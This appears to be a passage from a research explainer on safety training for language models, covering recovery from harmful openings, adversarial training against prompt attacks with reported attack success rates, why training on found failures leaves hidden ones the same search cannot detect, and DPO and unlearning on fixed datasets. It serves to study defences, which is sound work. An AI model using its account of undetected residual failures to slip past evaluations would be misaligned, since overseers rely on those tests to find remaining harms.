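For the last method, the researchers tried 32 random positions for each example and trained on the one where the model most strongly favored continuing the harm.

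Recovery from harmful openings carried over only partly to harmful text elsewhere, and it weakened when openings were longer than the 50 tokens used in training. The model trained on insertions did well in both positions and also resisted prompt attacks. An automated attack succeeded 2.5% of the time, down from 34.5% for the original model. RECAP also helped against five kinds of prompt attack that were not in its training, raising the Llama model's share of safe answers from 52–71% to 79–88%.

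Training on one kind of failure can substantially reduce others, so the objection is false if taken literally. But the protection is weaker against less similar failures and is not guaranteed to extend to all of them. Adversarial training cannot directly remove a behavior if the search never tries its trigger.

Adversarial training also makes the search it relies on less useful as a test. Suppose a search can find nine of a model's ten kinds of failure, and training removes those nine. The same search would then find nothing, even though one kind remains. To learn what is left, a developer needs a different search or an estimate that doesn't depend on finding a failure.

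### Fixed sets of bad examples

Direct preference optimization (DPO) usually trains on pairs of responses from a fixed dataset. Training can lower the probability of the worse response without the model having to produce it, so that response's current probability hardly affects how quickly it falls. In the two-response model, with DPO's usual strength parameter β at 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, a hundredfold reduction takes about 52 time units whether the bad response starts at 1% or at one in a billion. The next hundredfold reduction takes about 69.

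Training on a fixed dataset can reach extremely unlikely responses, as long as the dataset contains them. In the tabular model, a DPO update leaves the logits of all responses outside the pair unchanged, so their probabilities change only through normalization. In a real network, the correction can generalize to other wordings and other kinds of harm, but Zhao and colleagues warn that it may not reach failures missing from or under-represented in the data.

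The same warning applies to *unlearning*, which is meant to remove specific knowledge or behavior from a model. Unlearning methods usually require developers to know in advance what to remove.

A fixed dataset can cover either kind of rarity, since it can pair an ordinary prompt with a very unlikely response or describe a situation that users seldom create. However, it doesn't adapt as the model changes. If training suppresses the failures in the dataset but makes a different one more common, the dataset won't include an example of the new failure until someone finds and adds one.
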